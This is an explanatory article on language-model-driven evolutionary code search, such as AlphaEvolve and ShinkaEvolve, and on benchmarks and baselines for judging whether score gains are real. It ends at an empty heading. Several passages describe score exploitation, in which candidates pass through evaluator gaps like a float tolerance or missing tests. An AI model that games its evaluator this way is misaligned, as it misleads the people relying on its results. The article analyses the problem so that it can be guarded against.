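# Algorithms found by language models against a fixed score: how the gains are tested and what counts as new

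## How a language model searches for better algorithms

An evolutionary coding agent uses a large language model to search for better algorithms by trial and error. A person supplies a working program to improve and a second program that scores it. The language model, a text predictor trained on huge amounts of writing and code, proposes a change. The system runs and scores the changed program, and if the score is good enough, keeps it as material for the next request to the model. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times, and in one early system it repeated about a million times. The stored programs improve over these cycles without any retraining of the language model.

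A candidate is a program that the model proposes. The score function is the fixed program that runs each candidate and returns a number; some papers call it the "utility", "fitness" or "evaluator". The repeated cycle of proposing and scoring is the search loop. Engineers have used such loops on data-centre scheduling, chip circuits and warehouse routes, and mathematicians have used them on open problems. The result is always a better score, and the hard part is working out why it improved.

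### One turn of the loop

A small geometry problem turns up again and again in this field. Place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size and may touch, but they may not overlap or cross the edge of the square. If circle i has centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, a packing is a list of 78 numbers, and it is valid when

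rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle,

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ for every pair of circles.

The score is the sum of the 26 radii. A five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1, plus a tiny circle in one of the gaps, scores about 2.541. Packomania, a website that keeps packing records, lists a packing that scores 2.635983, which is less than 0.1 above that simple arrangement.

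The loop starts from a task description in ordinary language. The blogger alfredclwong (2025) wrote one that asks for a Python function returning 26 rows of (x, y, r). It states the score and the time limit of 600 seconds, and says that a function scores 0 if it runs over time or returns an invalid packing. It also mentions the best score other researchers had reached, 2.635, and warns that hard-coded solutions will not work well. That warning is a person's advice about what sort of program to write, so it steers the search from the start.

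The search then needs a starting program, which has to run but doesn't have to be good. In *OpenEvolve*, a slide deck on an open-source system of the same name, Sharma started with one circle in the middle, a ring of eight around it and an outer ring of sixteen. The outer ring has a radius of 0.7, which puts twelve of its sixteen centres outside the square unless later code moves them back inside.

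The language model receives this program, its score and usually a few other programs, and it returns an edit. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on Google DeepMind's system, describes edits written as search-and-replace blocks, each containing an exact stretch of the current code and its replacement. Markers in the file show which parts the model can change, and the score function is outside those parts. For the circles, an edit might replace the rings with staggered rows.

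The system applies the edit and runs the result, normally in a sandbox with limits on time and memory. The validity check, the part of the score function that rejects outputs that break the rules, then compares all 325 pairs of circles and checks every circle against the four edges. Because computers store decimals inexactly, the check has to allow a tiny overlap, up to 10⁻⁹ in alfredclwong's version. A candidate that increased every radius by half this tolerance would still pass, and its sum of radii would rise by 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. That is enough to create a false record at the eighth decimal place, though far too little to matter at the fourth.

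Systems differ in how they handle programs that fail. FunSearch discards them (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives them a score of zero and saves the error logs, so that later prompts can include what went wrong.

Valid candidates get their score, and the system now has to choose which programs to build on. Always editing the current best is the obvious rule. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, found that it climbs quickly and then gets stuck. Their own rule picks program i as a parent with a probability proportional to

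wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − F_median)) × 1 / (1 + Nᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the program's score, Nᵢ is the number of offspring it already has, σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly the score counts. A high scorer with twenty offspring can lose its turn to a slightly worse program with none. Many systems also keep several separate populations, known as islands, so that one early success does not take over everything. Every four hours FunSearch wipes out the worse half of its islands and restarts each of them from the best program of a surviving one.

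The chosen parents and their scores go into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. In Sharma's run, the tenth generation had a central circle with six others packed around it, and the hundredth had staggered rows. The loop had started by editing packings, but the final program passed all the centres and radii to SLSQP, a standard numerical optimiser in a free Python library, and returned the result.

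People decide whether that is allowed. They also decide whether a candidate should list coordinates, construct a packing by a rule, or search for one within a time limit. These choices about what a candidate must output and how to score it are called the problem formulation. For many of their mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues had candidates search. Each candidate was given the best construction so far and a fixed time, for instance 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. For 26 circles, AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum of radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

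### The same thing in symbols

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote the setup down formally. A utility u has two parts: a function that gives any piece of text a numerical score, and a description of that function, which may simply be its source code. A task is a pair (u, s), where s is the starting solution. An improver I is a program that takes a task and a language model L and returns a new solution

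s′ = I(u, s, L),

ideally one for which u(s′) is much larger than u(s). In the packing problem u is the sum of the radii (or zero), s is the program with the rings, and I is everything else in the loop.

STOP then applies the improver to its own code, so it needs a way to score improvers. What one would like to know is the expected utility over the whole distribution 𝒟 of tasks that the improver might ever face:

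ū(I) = E₍ᵤ,ₛ₎∼𝒟 [ u(I(u, s, L)) ].

Nobody can compute that. STOP uses the average over a finite sample D of tasks instead:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ₍ᵤ,ₛ₎∈D u(I(u, s, L)).

Each round produces the next improver by Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L), with the same language model throughout.

The average û can differ from the true aim for several reasons. A search that keeps whichever improver has the highest û will favour ones that happened to do well on that sample, so the winner's û tends to overstate how good it is. The sample may also be narrow. In STOP's main experiment, D held five copies of a single task, in which a program sees ten-bit strings, some with wrong labels, and has to find the hidden rule behind the labels. A good average on that task is little evidence of performance on others, and Zelikman and colleagues tested transfer to five other tasks separately. Finally, u can be wrong, as it once was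 in STOP's own experiments. This is the worst case, because ū and û then contain the same mistake, and a larger sample only estimates the wrong quantity more precisely.

The standard precaution against the first of these difficulties is to divide the problems into a search set, whose scores guide the search, and a held-out set, which the search never uses and researchers keep for the final measurement. (When the candidates are themselves learning algorithms, these sets are usually called meta-train and meta-test.) STOP scored its candidates on 20 instances of the bit-string puzzle and tested the resulting improvers on 50 new ones, where GPT-4's improvers got better over the rounds and GPT-3.5's got worse. The 26-circle problem needs no held-out set because there is only one square to pack and the packing itself is the goal.

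### From genetic programming to a cloud product

Genetic programming, which dates back to at least the early 1990s, searches for better programs by randomly changing and combining existing ones and keeping those that score well. Its weakness is that someone has to design the set of allowed changes for each problem, which, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out, requires knowledge of the problem or its likely solution. A language model trained on a large amount of human-written code doesn't need this design work, and it makes more sensible changes than random ones.

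FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, showed that this kind of search could produce new mathematics. It evolved one short function inside a fixed skeleton, drew on the order of a million samples from a fairly small model, and found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language and can spend hours evaluating one candidate. It needs only thousands of samples because it uses better models. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications.

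Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but others quickly rebuilt the system. The announcement *OpenEvolve* (2025) came out six days after AlphaEvolve's. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve that September. Lange and colleagues reported that it beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result within 150 evaluations.

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) write in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that a customer must supply a seed program and an evaluator, which runs on the customer's side. The payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks and reports that it doubled the throughput of a large training pipeline. FM Logistic reports warehouse routes that are 10.4% better. These are customers' figures in a vendor's announcement, without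 the test conditions, so they are better evidence of what people use the system for than of how much it improves results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google's engineers regularly use the system in designing the company's AI chips, and that it cut the excess data that the Spanner database writes by 20%. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls the system unsuitable for linear programming and similar problems, where existing algorithms give exact answers and will probably do better. The same page marks FunSearch as "legacy".

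The newest work bases the score on proofs rather than test runs. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), teams of Gemini 4 agents write quantum programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Ordinary computers can test quantum algorithms only on small or restricted cases, so test runs can't score the programs at the sizes that matter. The agents prove that a program is correct and how many resources it needs. The resources needed fell by a factor of 290 for quantum arithmetic and 12 for a simulation relevant to fusion.

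### Three kinds of score

Those proofs belong with the most trustworthy kind of score, an exact check of an object the search produced. FunSearch's cap sets are a simpler example. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. The record set has 512 vectors, and a computer can check all 22 million triples and get the same answer every time. Only four of 140 FunSearch runs reached 512, but one would have been enough, because a set found by luck can be checked in the same way. The packing score is nearly as trustworthy, apart from the tolerance.

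Running time is a measurement that varies slightly from run to run, and a change that helps on one chip may do nothing on another. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a speed-up of "up to" 32.5% for FlashAttention, a routine central to many language models, but that figure is for particular hardware and inputs. Measuring speed also doesn't establish correctness. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, the new circuit had to pass a separate verification that it still did the same job.

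The remaining kind of score is an average over sampled problems or random runs. In online bin packing, a rule must put each item into a bin as it arrives, using as few bins as possible. Nobody can try every sequence of items, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues scored each rule on a generated sample, then tested the best one on four standard benchmark sets. "Best fit", a common rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum on the benchmark with the smallest instances; FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more. On the largest instances, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%. These percentages could differ on sequences unlike the benchmarks. Randomness inside the program also makes scores noisier. Lange and colleagues evolved programs that call a language model to answer 30 competition mathematics questions, and they ran every candidate three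 times because the answers vary.

Plenty of real scores mix these, such as a running time averaged over sampled inputs, with a pass-or-fail test of correctness on top.

### What a fixed score buys, and what it costs

A fixed score function makes it possible to compare any two candidates, such as the 5th and the 5,000th, without a person reviewing either. Klarna's engineers could hardly have reviewed 6,000 programs carefully in three weeks. The score function also detects the characteristic failure of language models, code that looks right but is wrong, as long as the error affects the score.

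InfoQ (2026), reporting on AlphaEvolve's general release, warned that the search "will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure". Its example was fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss. A programmer may write such code once by accident, but a search loop that gives it a high score will keep it and generate new candidates from it. Errors that lower the score do much less damage because the affected candidates drop out.

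The score function deserves at least as much work as the search. The retailer Coolblue, which used AlphaEvolve on its sales forecasts, chose to combine accuracy over the first 7 days with accuracy over the full 28 and to add a strict penalty for forecasting too little. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes people spending many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In practice, the score stays fixed during a run, but people revise it between runs, often because they did not like what the last run found, so scores from before and after a revision are not comparable.

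When a score has gone up, any of these may be the reason, and more than one can be true of the same program:

- The candidate is a better algorithm, and it would also beat the old one on new problems and under a fresh, independently written test.
- The measurement was lucky, since the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the winner is (selection bias).
- The candidate fits the particular problems in the search set and loses some or all of its advantage on held-out ones.
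- The candidate earns its score through an error or omission in the score function, without doing the intended task (score exploitation).
- The program is the old one with better-tuned constants.
- The search has found a known method again, perhaps one that the language model met in its training data.

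## Benchmarks and what each keeps fixed

How easy it is to distinguish the six explanations for a higher score depends on decisions made before the search begins. A benchmark for these systems is a set of tasks plus five such decisions: what the system may edit, which score guides the search, which score decides the result, what baseline the result has to beat, and how large the budget is. In FunSearch's bin-packing experiment, the model could edit one short function, scores on generated sequences of items guided the search, and the final score came from standard benchmark sets. The baseline was best fit, and the budget was a number of samples from the language model.

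Six benchmark suites cover most of the range of tasks. One is the set of mathematics problems that Google DeepMind ran AlphaEvolve on. ALE-Bench uses programming contests from the Japanese company AtCoder, and MLE-bench uses data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. In KernelBench, models write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs). In DiscoBench, agents redesign parts of machine-learning algorithms, and in AI4AI-Bench they can rewrite a whole training procedure.

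| Suite | What the system may edit | Score it sees | Score that decides | What it has to beat | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve mathematics problems | A program that builds or searches for a mathematical object | Quality of the object | The same | Best published result | Fixed time per candidate, no common total |
| ALE-Bench | A whole program | Public test cases | Private test cases | Human contestants | 4 hours in the main experiments |
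| MLE-bench | Everything, starting from the data | The agent's own validation | Hidden test data from the same competition | Kaggle's human leaderboard | Usually 24 hours |
| KernelBench | GPU code for a given operation | Correctness and running time | The same | The standard PyTorch version | Set by each experimenter |
| DiscoBench | Chosen modules only | Meta-train datasets | Meta-test datasets | The same code with no module changed | 24 hours and 80 or 100 actions |
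| AI4AI-Bench | Everything except the evaluation | A cheap proxy | A hidden metric, after a fresh run | The original code, run the same way | 4 hours of work, then a run of up to 12 hours |

The suites differ most in how far they separate the score a system sees while it works from the score used for the final result. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent submit up to four times and returns a test-set score each time. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent's best test-set result over all its iterations as the headline number. Because the test data help select this result, it carries some selection bias. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It gives an agent 12 or 24 hours to program another agent, with feedback from a development set, and the script that unlocks the test set enters the agent's container only after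 the time has run out.

### Published records and human contestants

For an open mathematical problem, the obvious baseline is the best published answer. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several and fell short on others. The researchers published everything they had tried, even briefly, which is unusual and helps readers judge the successes against the number of attempts.

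Most of these runs looked for one good object, as in the circle-packing problem. In what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, a program has to work for every size of a problem, and its score is an average over many sizes. One such problem takes place in a three-dimensional grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and coordinates wrap around at p. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. For primes one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve found sets with at most

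p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 13 that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms and an error term proportional to p, so the improvement is real but slight.

This suite lets users write their own score functions, choose their own budgets and put their own advice in the prompt. The advice can greatly affect the result. In a related problem about sets in a plane of q² points, smaller sets are again better, and a known construction already left out about q^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve at first left out only on the order of q log q. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that the smaller size was possible, without saying how, and it found several constructions of that size. They also report that experts in a problem always got better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did. A record from this suite is therefore good evidence about the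 mathematical object but much weaker evidence about what the system can do alone.

Cost is just as hard to compare. On one simple problem about functions, many runs with a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, and on the harder problem in the plane it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Records also go out of date, so a claim to beat the best known result needs a date. Later work had improved on some of AlphaEvolve's first results by the time Georgiev and colleagues wrote, and *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a newer collection of open problems, cites a July 2026 version of their online problem repository.

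Contests allow a comparison with people who tried the same problems under the same rules. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 AtCoder contests whose problems are too hard to solve exactly. A typical problem is to plan a short delivery route on which every pickup comes before its drop-off. An agent can test its program on public cases, generate more cases and look at pictures of what the program does. Private test cases then decide the score of its submission. Its rank among the human contestants becomes a "performance" number, usually between 0 and 3500, by a method similar to chess ratings.

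A model's ranking depends on how these 40 numbers are combined. AtCoder's own rating rewards high results and hardly penalises poor ones, to encourage people to enter and take risks. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which revised its programs for four hours per problem, earned a rating of 2104, in the top 11.8% of human users, but its plain average was 1520, in the top 22.3%. It reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5% of the problems, while people with similar ratings reach that level 56.2% of the time. Imajuku and colleagues recommend the plain average for AI systems, and they are surely right.

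Contestants given the same number of hours can also use very different amounts of money and computation. On a ten-problem subset, an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1264 with expert advice in its prompt. A broader search raised the average to 1879 but also raised the cost per problem from about $11 to about $100. The agent wrote roughly 1,000 programs per problem, which no human contestant could do. In the long contests, people had the advantage in time, with one or two weeks compared with the agents' four hours. All these models date from 2025, so the results help show how the measurement works but are weak evidence about current systems.

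MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions, gives agents data and a description but no starting code. The agent writes all the code and submits predictions for examples whose answers it cannot see. Zou and colleagues object that, without starting code, a sound idea can fail because of a coding mistake. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*. The hidden examples come from the same dataset the agent used to develop its method, so a win shows only that the method suits that dataset. That is enough for a Kaggle contestant, but someone looking for a new algorithm also needs to know whether it works on other datasets.

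### Tests built only after the search ends

Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen, a program that generates tasks. It holds working code for 14 areas of machine learning and divides each into modules, such as the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's weights) and the network's architecture. A short configuration file lists which modules the agent may edit, which datasets it can experiment on and which will test the result.

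One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The language model agent may edit two files, one for the loss function and one for the network architecture. Both start empty apart from a description of their inputs and outputs. The agent can experiment in two environments: Ant, a simulated walking robot, and Freeway, a simplified Atari game. It writes code, trains on both, reads the scores and tries again.

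When the agent has finished, DiscoGen builds a second copy of the code for two other environments, a robot-arm task called Pusher and a survival game called Craftax. Until then, the agent's files contained nothing about either one. DiscoGen carries over only the editable modules and rebuilds every other file from scratch, so an agent would gain nothing by altering the training loop or the scoring code. The agent's modules then train new models in both environments, and those scores are the meta-test result.

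For an area with m modules, d datasets and b versions of the base code, the number of possible tasks is

N = 6b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

The 6 is three objectives (performance, time or energy) multiplied by two starting points (empty modules or standard ones). Each module is editable or fixed, and at least one must be editable. Each dataset is in meta-train, in meta-test or unused, and the last two terms remove the arrangements in which meta-train or meta-test is empty. Greenhouse gas prediction, with two modules, four datasets and one code version, gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

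The total is about 99 billion tasks, but most are rearrangements of the same material. Multi-agent reinforcement learning alone accounts for 98% of them because it has 17 datasets to divide up, while the median area has 59,622 tasks. The rankings of agents are more informative about variety. They correlate at about 0.4 across tasks, where 1 would mean the agents ranked in the same order on every task. This figure is rough because only three models were ranked.

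DiscoBench is a small fixed selection of these tasks for comparing agents. In each area it has one task per module, plus one in which the agent must write all the modules. Agents had 24 hours and 80 actions, or 100 actions when they had to write every module. Running a script or reading a file counted as an action. Every model made three attempts at each task. Goldie and colleagues compared agents in pairs on the same dataset and turned the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of about 91%. The ratings are relative, so they show which agents tend to win but not how much a program improved.

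The test used three models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B. Goldie and colleagues chose them partly because they cost roughly 10 to 50 cents per task. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the three, produced working code in 71.3% of attempts with one open module and 40.5% with all modules open. No model earned a higher rating than the untouched code on either the meta-train or the meta-test datasets. These results are not evidence that the strongest models would also rate below the untouched code.

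The empty files made the tasks harder. In a separate comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2, 92.4% of attempts worked when the agent started from standard modules, compared with 75.4% when it started from empty ones. But the algorithms that began from standard modules often stayed close to them, so a benchmark designer who wants new ideas may have to start from empty files and accept more broken programs.

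### Rerunning the source code from scratch

In *AI4AI-Bench* (August 2026), Chi, Li and colleagues try to measure whether agents can improve the way a model learns. They argue that older suites reward other things. In Kaggle competitions, the learning algorithm is usually a library routine that the agent never opens. Speed suites such as KernelBench reward agents for making a fixed calculation run faster, and the chip limits how much they can gain.

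Their suite consists of ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm. One teaches a small language model to program, another makes a model forget chosen facts, and another prunes a model by removing most of its weights. An attempt goes like this:

1. The agent gets the repository, a starting model and one Nvidia B300 GPU for 4 hours. It can edit the code, train models and consult a cheap proxy score as often as it likes.
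2. At the end it hands in its changes to the source code. Trained weights, saved data and notes all stay behind.
3. A fresh container applies the changes and runs the code from the beginning for up to 12 hours.
4. An evaluator that the agent has never had access to scores the last three saved versions of the model, and the best one counts. The researchers fixed this evaluator before the first run.
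5. The original code goes through the same procedure on the same hardware, and its score is the baseline.

(For pruning, and for a task that averages existing models, the original code does no training, so there the container simply runs the submission once.)

In one task, a language model with 3 billion parameters is trained to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The agent sees how many boards its model solves in four practice banks, but the result is scored on 512 other boards. The starting model solves 60 of the 512, and the original training procedure raises that to 87. Five of the 29 configurations that Chi and colleagues tested solved all 512.

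The rerun means that an agent can't make up for bad code with a lucky model from the 4-hour session or with anything it left on the disk. Luck in the final run can still affect the score, and each configuration attempted each task only once. According to the Sokoban instructions, one training run is not a complete estimate of the noise.

The comparison with the original code is also unequal. The submission and the original code each have up to 12 hours, but the original Sokoban procedure finishes training in about 46 minutes, while the agent is told to write a procedure that uses the long run. A submission could therefore win partly by training for longer. A fairer test would add a second baseline in which the original algorithm trains for as long as the submission.

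### Ten metrics on one scale

AI4AI-Bench's tasks produce solve rates, an aesthetic score for pictures, a perplexity and other numbers that nobody can sensibly average. Chi and colleagues convert each result x to a score σ between 0 and 1. The original algorithm gets 0.1 and the best possible result gets 1.0:

σ(x) = 0.1 × (φ(x) − φ₀) / (φ_b − φ₀) if x is no better than the original,

σ(x) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ_b) / (φ* − φ_b) if x is better.

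The function φ converts the metric to units where higher is better and equal steps mean equal progress. In those units, φ_b is the original algorithm's result, φ* is the optimum, and φ₀ is the result of a model with no information about the task. An attempt that returns no model scores 0.

The choice of φ makes a large difference to the pruning task, which uses perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as unsure of the next piece of text, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 options. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. The original pruning method gives 53.4, and one submission cut that to 16.2. On the raw scale it closed

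(53.4 − 16.2) / (53.4 − 1) = 71%

of the distance to the optimum. But perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so the logarithm is the natural unit:

(ln 53.4 − ln 16.2) / (ln 53.4 − ln 1) = (3.98 − 2.79) / 3.98 = 30%.

The score is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37, compared with 0.74 on the raw scale. The logarithm is the better choice because it counts each halving of perplexity as equal progress and is consistent with the suite's graph-generation task, whose metric is already a log-likelihood.

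The slope of the score changes at 0.1, the baseline's score. In the task that averages existing image models, the baseline accuracy is 68.6%. Gaining one percentage point adds 0.029 to the score, while losing one subtracts 0.0015, about a twentieth as much. The mean over many attempts can therefore be well above 0.1 even if the typical attempt made no improvement, so it is best read alongside the number of attempts that fell below the baseline.

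The top of the scale is also out of reach for some tasks. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty. Wu and colleagues instead scaled InnovatorBench so that the baseline scores near 0 and a reference solution based on a published paper scores near 80. This allows an agent to be compared with known human work, but only on problems that people have already solved.

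### What agents have scored on AI4AI-Bench

Chi and colleagues tested six models, most of them at several reasoning settings. The mean score across all 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, which corresponds to going about 17% of the way from the original algorithms to the optimum. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.191 and Kimi K3 0.174. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original code, including 19 that returned no usable model. The mean rose from 0.094 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.196 at the highest. Fewer than half of the submissions changed how the model learns.

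The averages depend heavily on Sokoban. Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score on it at three of its five settings and did poorly at the other two. Without Sokoban, its average falls from 0.250 to about 0.205, and its best setting becomes maximum effort instead of medium. It would still rank first, but differences between settings that depend on one run of one task aren't very reliable.

The 0.250 reflects what agents could do in the summer of 2026. Stronger models have come out since August, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, so newer agents may well beat that figure.

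### Overlapping data and leaked problems

In some AI4AI-Bench tasks, the agent can see part of the data that the hidden evaluator uses. In the reward-model task, which trains a model to judge which of two answers is better, 512 of the 2,985 test pairs are visible to the agent as its proxy. In the model-averaging task, the proxy is 2,000 of the 10,000 test images. Chi and colleagues disclose this and explain that a full evaluation would take too much of the agent's four hours. They guarantee that no agent can compute its final score in advance. Other tasks separate the proxy from the final test more cleanly. One that trains a small model on mathematics uses one set of problems as the proxy and a different competition for the final score.

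For model averaging, the overlap could in principle account for the whole gain. The original method scores 68.6% and the best submission 70.1%. An agent that gained 7.5 points on the visible fifth of the images and nothing on the rest would produce the same rise. Overfitting that extreme is unlikely, since the agent mainly chooses 72 mixing weights, but a separate score on the other 8,000 images would show how much of the gain extends to images the agent couldn't see.

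Contamination is harder to measure. A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or their solutions were in the model's training data, and an agent with internet access can also look them up during the test. MLE-bench is especially exposed because its competitions and many of their solutions are public. Goldie and colleagues warn that an agent can appear to be good at research by reproducing a public solution.

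Imajuku and colleagues checked ALE-Bench for contamination by plotting each model's results by contest date, and saw no notable change around the date when its training data ended. One of them, a contest organiser, also read all 12 AI-written programs that had reached a performance of 2000 in the four-hour experiment and found none that closely resembled a leading human entry. This is decent evidence against contamination in those models, although a modest effect could go unnoticed with only 40 contests. It does not carry over to current models, because the newest contest in the suite dates from April 2025. A model released in late 2026 may have seen all 40, which would leave no later contests for comparison. AtCoder holds 10 to 18 of these contests a year, so testing on new problems is an easy remedy.

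Goldie and colleagues ran their tests before publishing DiscoBench, so the models could not have trained on it. Their paper now lists the meta-test datasets, and they plan a private version with datasets they have never mentioned in public. An agent could still score well on an unseen dataset by reproducing a good published method, because its model was trained on text about standard optimisers and loss functions. Chi and colleagues have released their tasks, their evaluators and every scored submission, which lets others check the results but also lets future models train on the winning answers.

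The mathematics problems partly guard against copying from training data, because a construction that beats every published bound can't be a copy of a published one. However, a construction that only matches the record could be a copy, and one that beats it slightly could be mostly copied. In the four-dimensional version of the Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve's set agreed exactly with a published construction, up to trivial changes of variable, everywhere outside a three-dimensional slice. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that construction, but it could still have been in the language model's training data.

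## Comparing a search system with simple baselines

AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592. The coordinates prove that the record is real, but not that evolutionary search was responsible for it. The same language model might have reached 593 if someone had asked it the same question a few thousand times and kept the best answer.

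Papers about new systems often fail to separate claims about the result from claims about the search method. Testing the result is enough to support a claim about it. A claim about the search method is causal, so it also needs an experiment to check whether a simpler method does worse with the same language model, prompt, problem formulation and budget. If any of those four differs, that difference could explain the gap in performance.

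### Two methods with almost no machinery

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, proposed two baselines for this purpose.

Independent random sampling sends the language model the same prompt repeatedly, so that no program influences another, then scores every program and keeps the best.

Sequential conditioned sampling also begins with a batch of programs from the plain prompt, 20 in the mathematical experiments. It then picks three at random from those that ran without errors, adds their code and scores to the prompt, and asks for a new program, until it has another 20. After ten such generations it throws everything away and starts again. Six rounds of this give 6 × 10 × 20 = 1,200 programs. A poor program that runs is as likely to enter the next prompt as the best one, so the method has none of the explicit selection that makes an evolutionary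 search evolutionary. (The scores do appear in the prompt, so the model can still build on the better of the three.)

Each baseline fits in a single Python file. Independent sampling has no settings of its own, sequential sampling has three, and ShinkaEvolve has tens.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared simple baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, because AlphaEvolve's own code was not public. Every method got $20 per problem and the same prompt with minimal advice. That is a decent budget for this kind of work, since ShinkaEvolve's original circle-packing run cost about $12. The $20 paid for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. The baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with two cheaper models from the same family.

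Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems, and sequential sampling on 6. Seven of the nine are below.

| Problem | Numbers to find | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | 3 | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn problem, 11 points | 22 | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
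| Packing 26 circles | 78 | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | No limit | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | No limit | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | No limit | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 11 per sphere | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

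The Heilbronn problem asks how to place points in a triangle of area 1 so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The kissing number problem is the one about spheres. The overlap and autocorrelation problems ask for a step function with any number of steps, and the sums-and-differences problem asks for a set of whole numbers of any size.

"Matched or beat" includes ties. Every method reached the same value on the uncertainty inequality and one other problem, which suggests that these problems were too easy to separate the methods. On the other seven problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on 2 and lost on 5, while sequential sampling won on 4 and lost on 3. Sequential sampling was therefore about as good as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling was somewhat worse. The average ranks show the same pattern, with 1.8 for sequential sampling, 1.9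 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.3 for independent sampling. The baselines were also quicker, taking 1 to 3 hours per problem compared with about 10 for ShinkaEvolve, because many of their programs can run at once.

The simple baselines did about as well as ShinkaEvolve at a budget of $20, but this does not make them comparable to AlphaEvolve. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, each of which asks for a fixed list of at most 78 numbers. AlphaEvolve did better on the other five, where the answer can be arbitrarily large or, in the sphere problem, has thousands of coordinates. The baselines found at most 438 spheres, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. ShinkaEvolve, which is also an evolutionary search, found even fewer, so this gap is not evidence for evolutionary search in general.

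AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger than that of the $20 comparison, and its users supplied more expert knowledge. On many problems its candidates also started from the best construction so far, while each program in the comparison had five minutes to produce its answer. Any of these differences could explain AlphaEvolve's lead on the large objects, but the published scores aren't enough to determine which.

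### Kaggle and AtCoder problems

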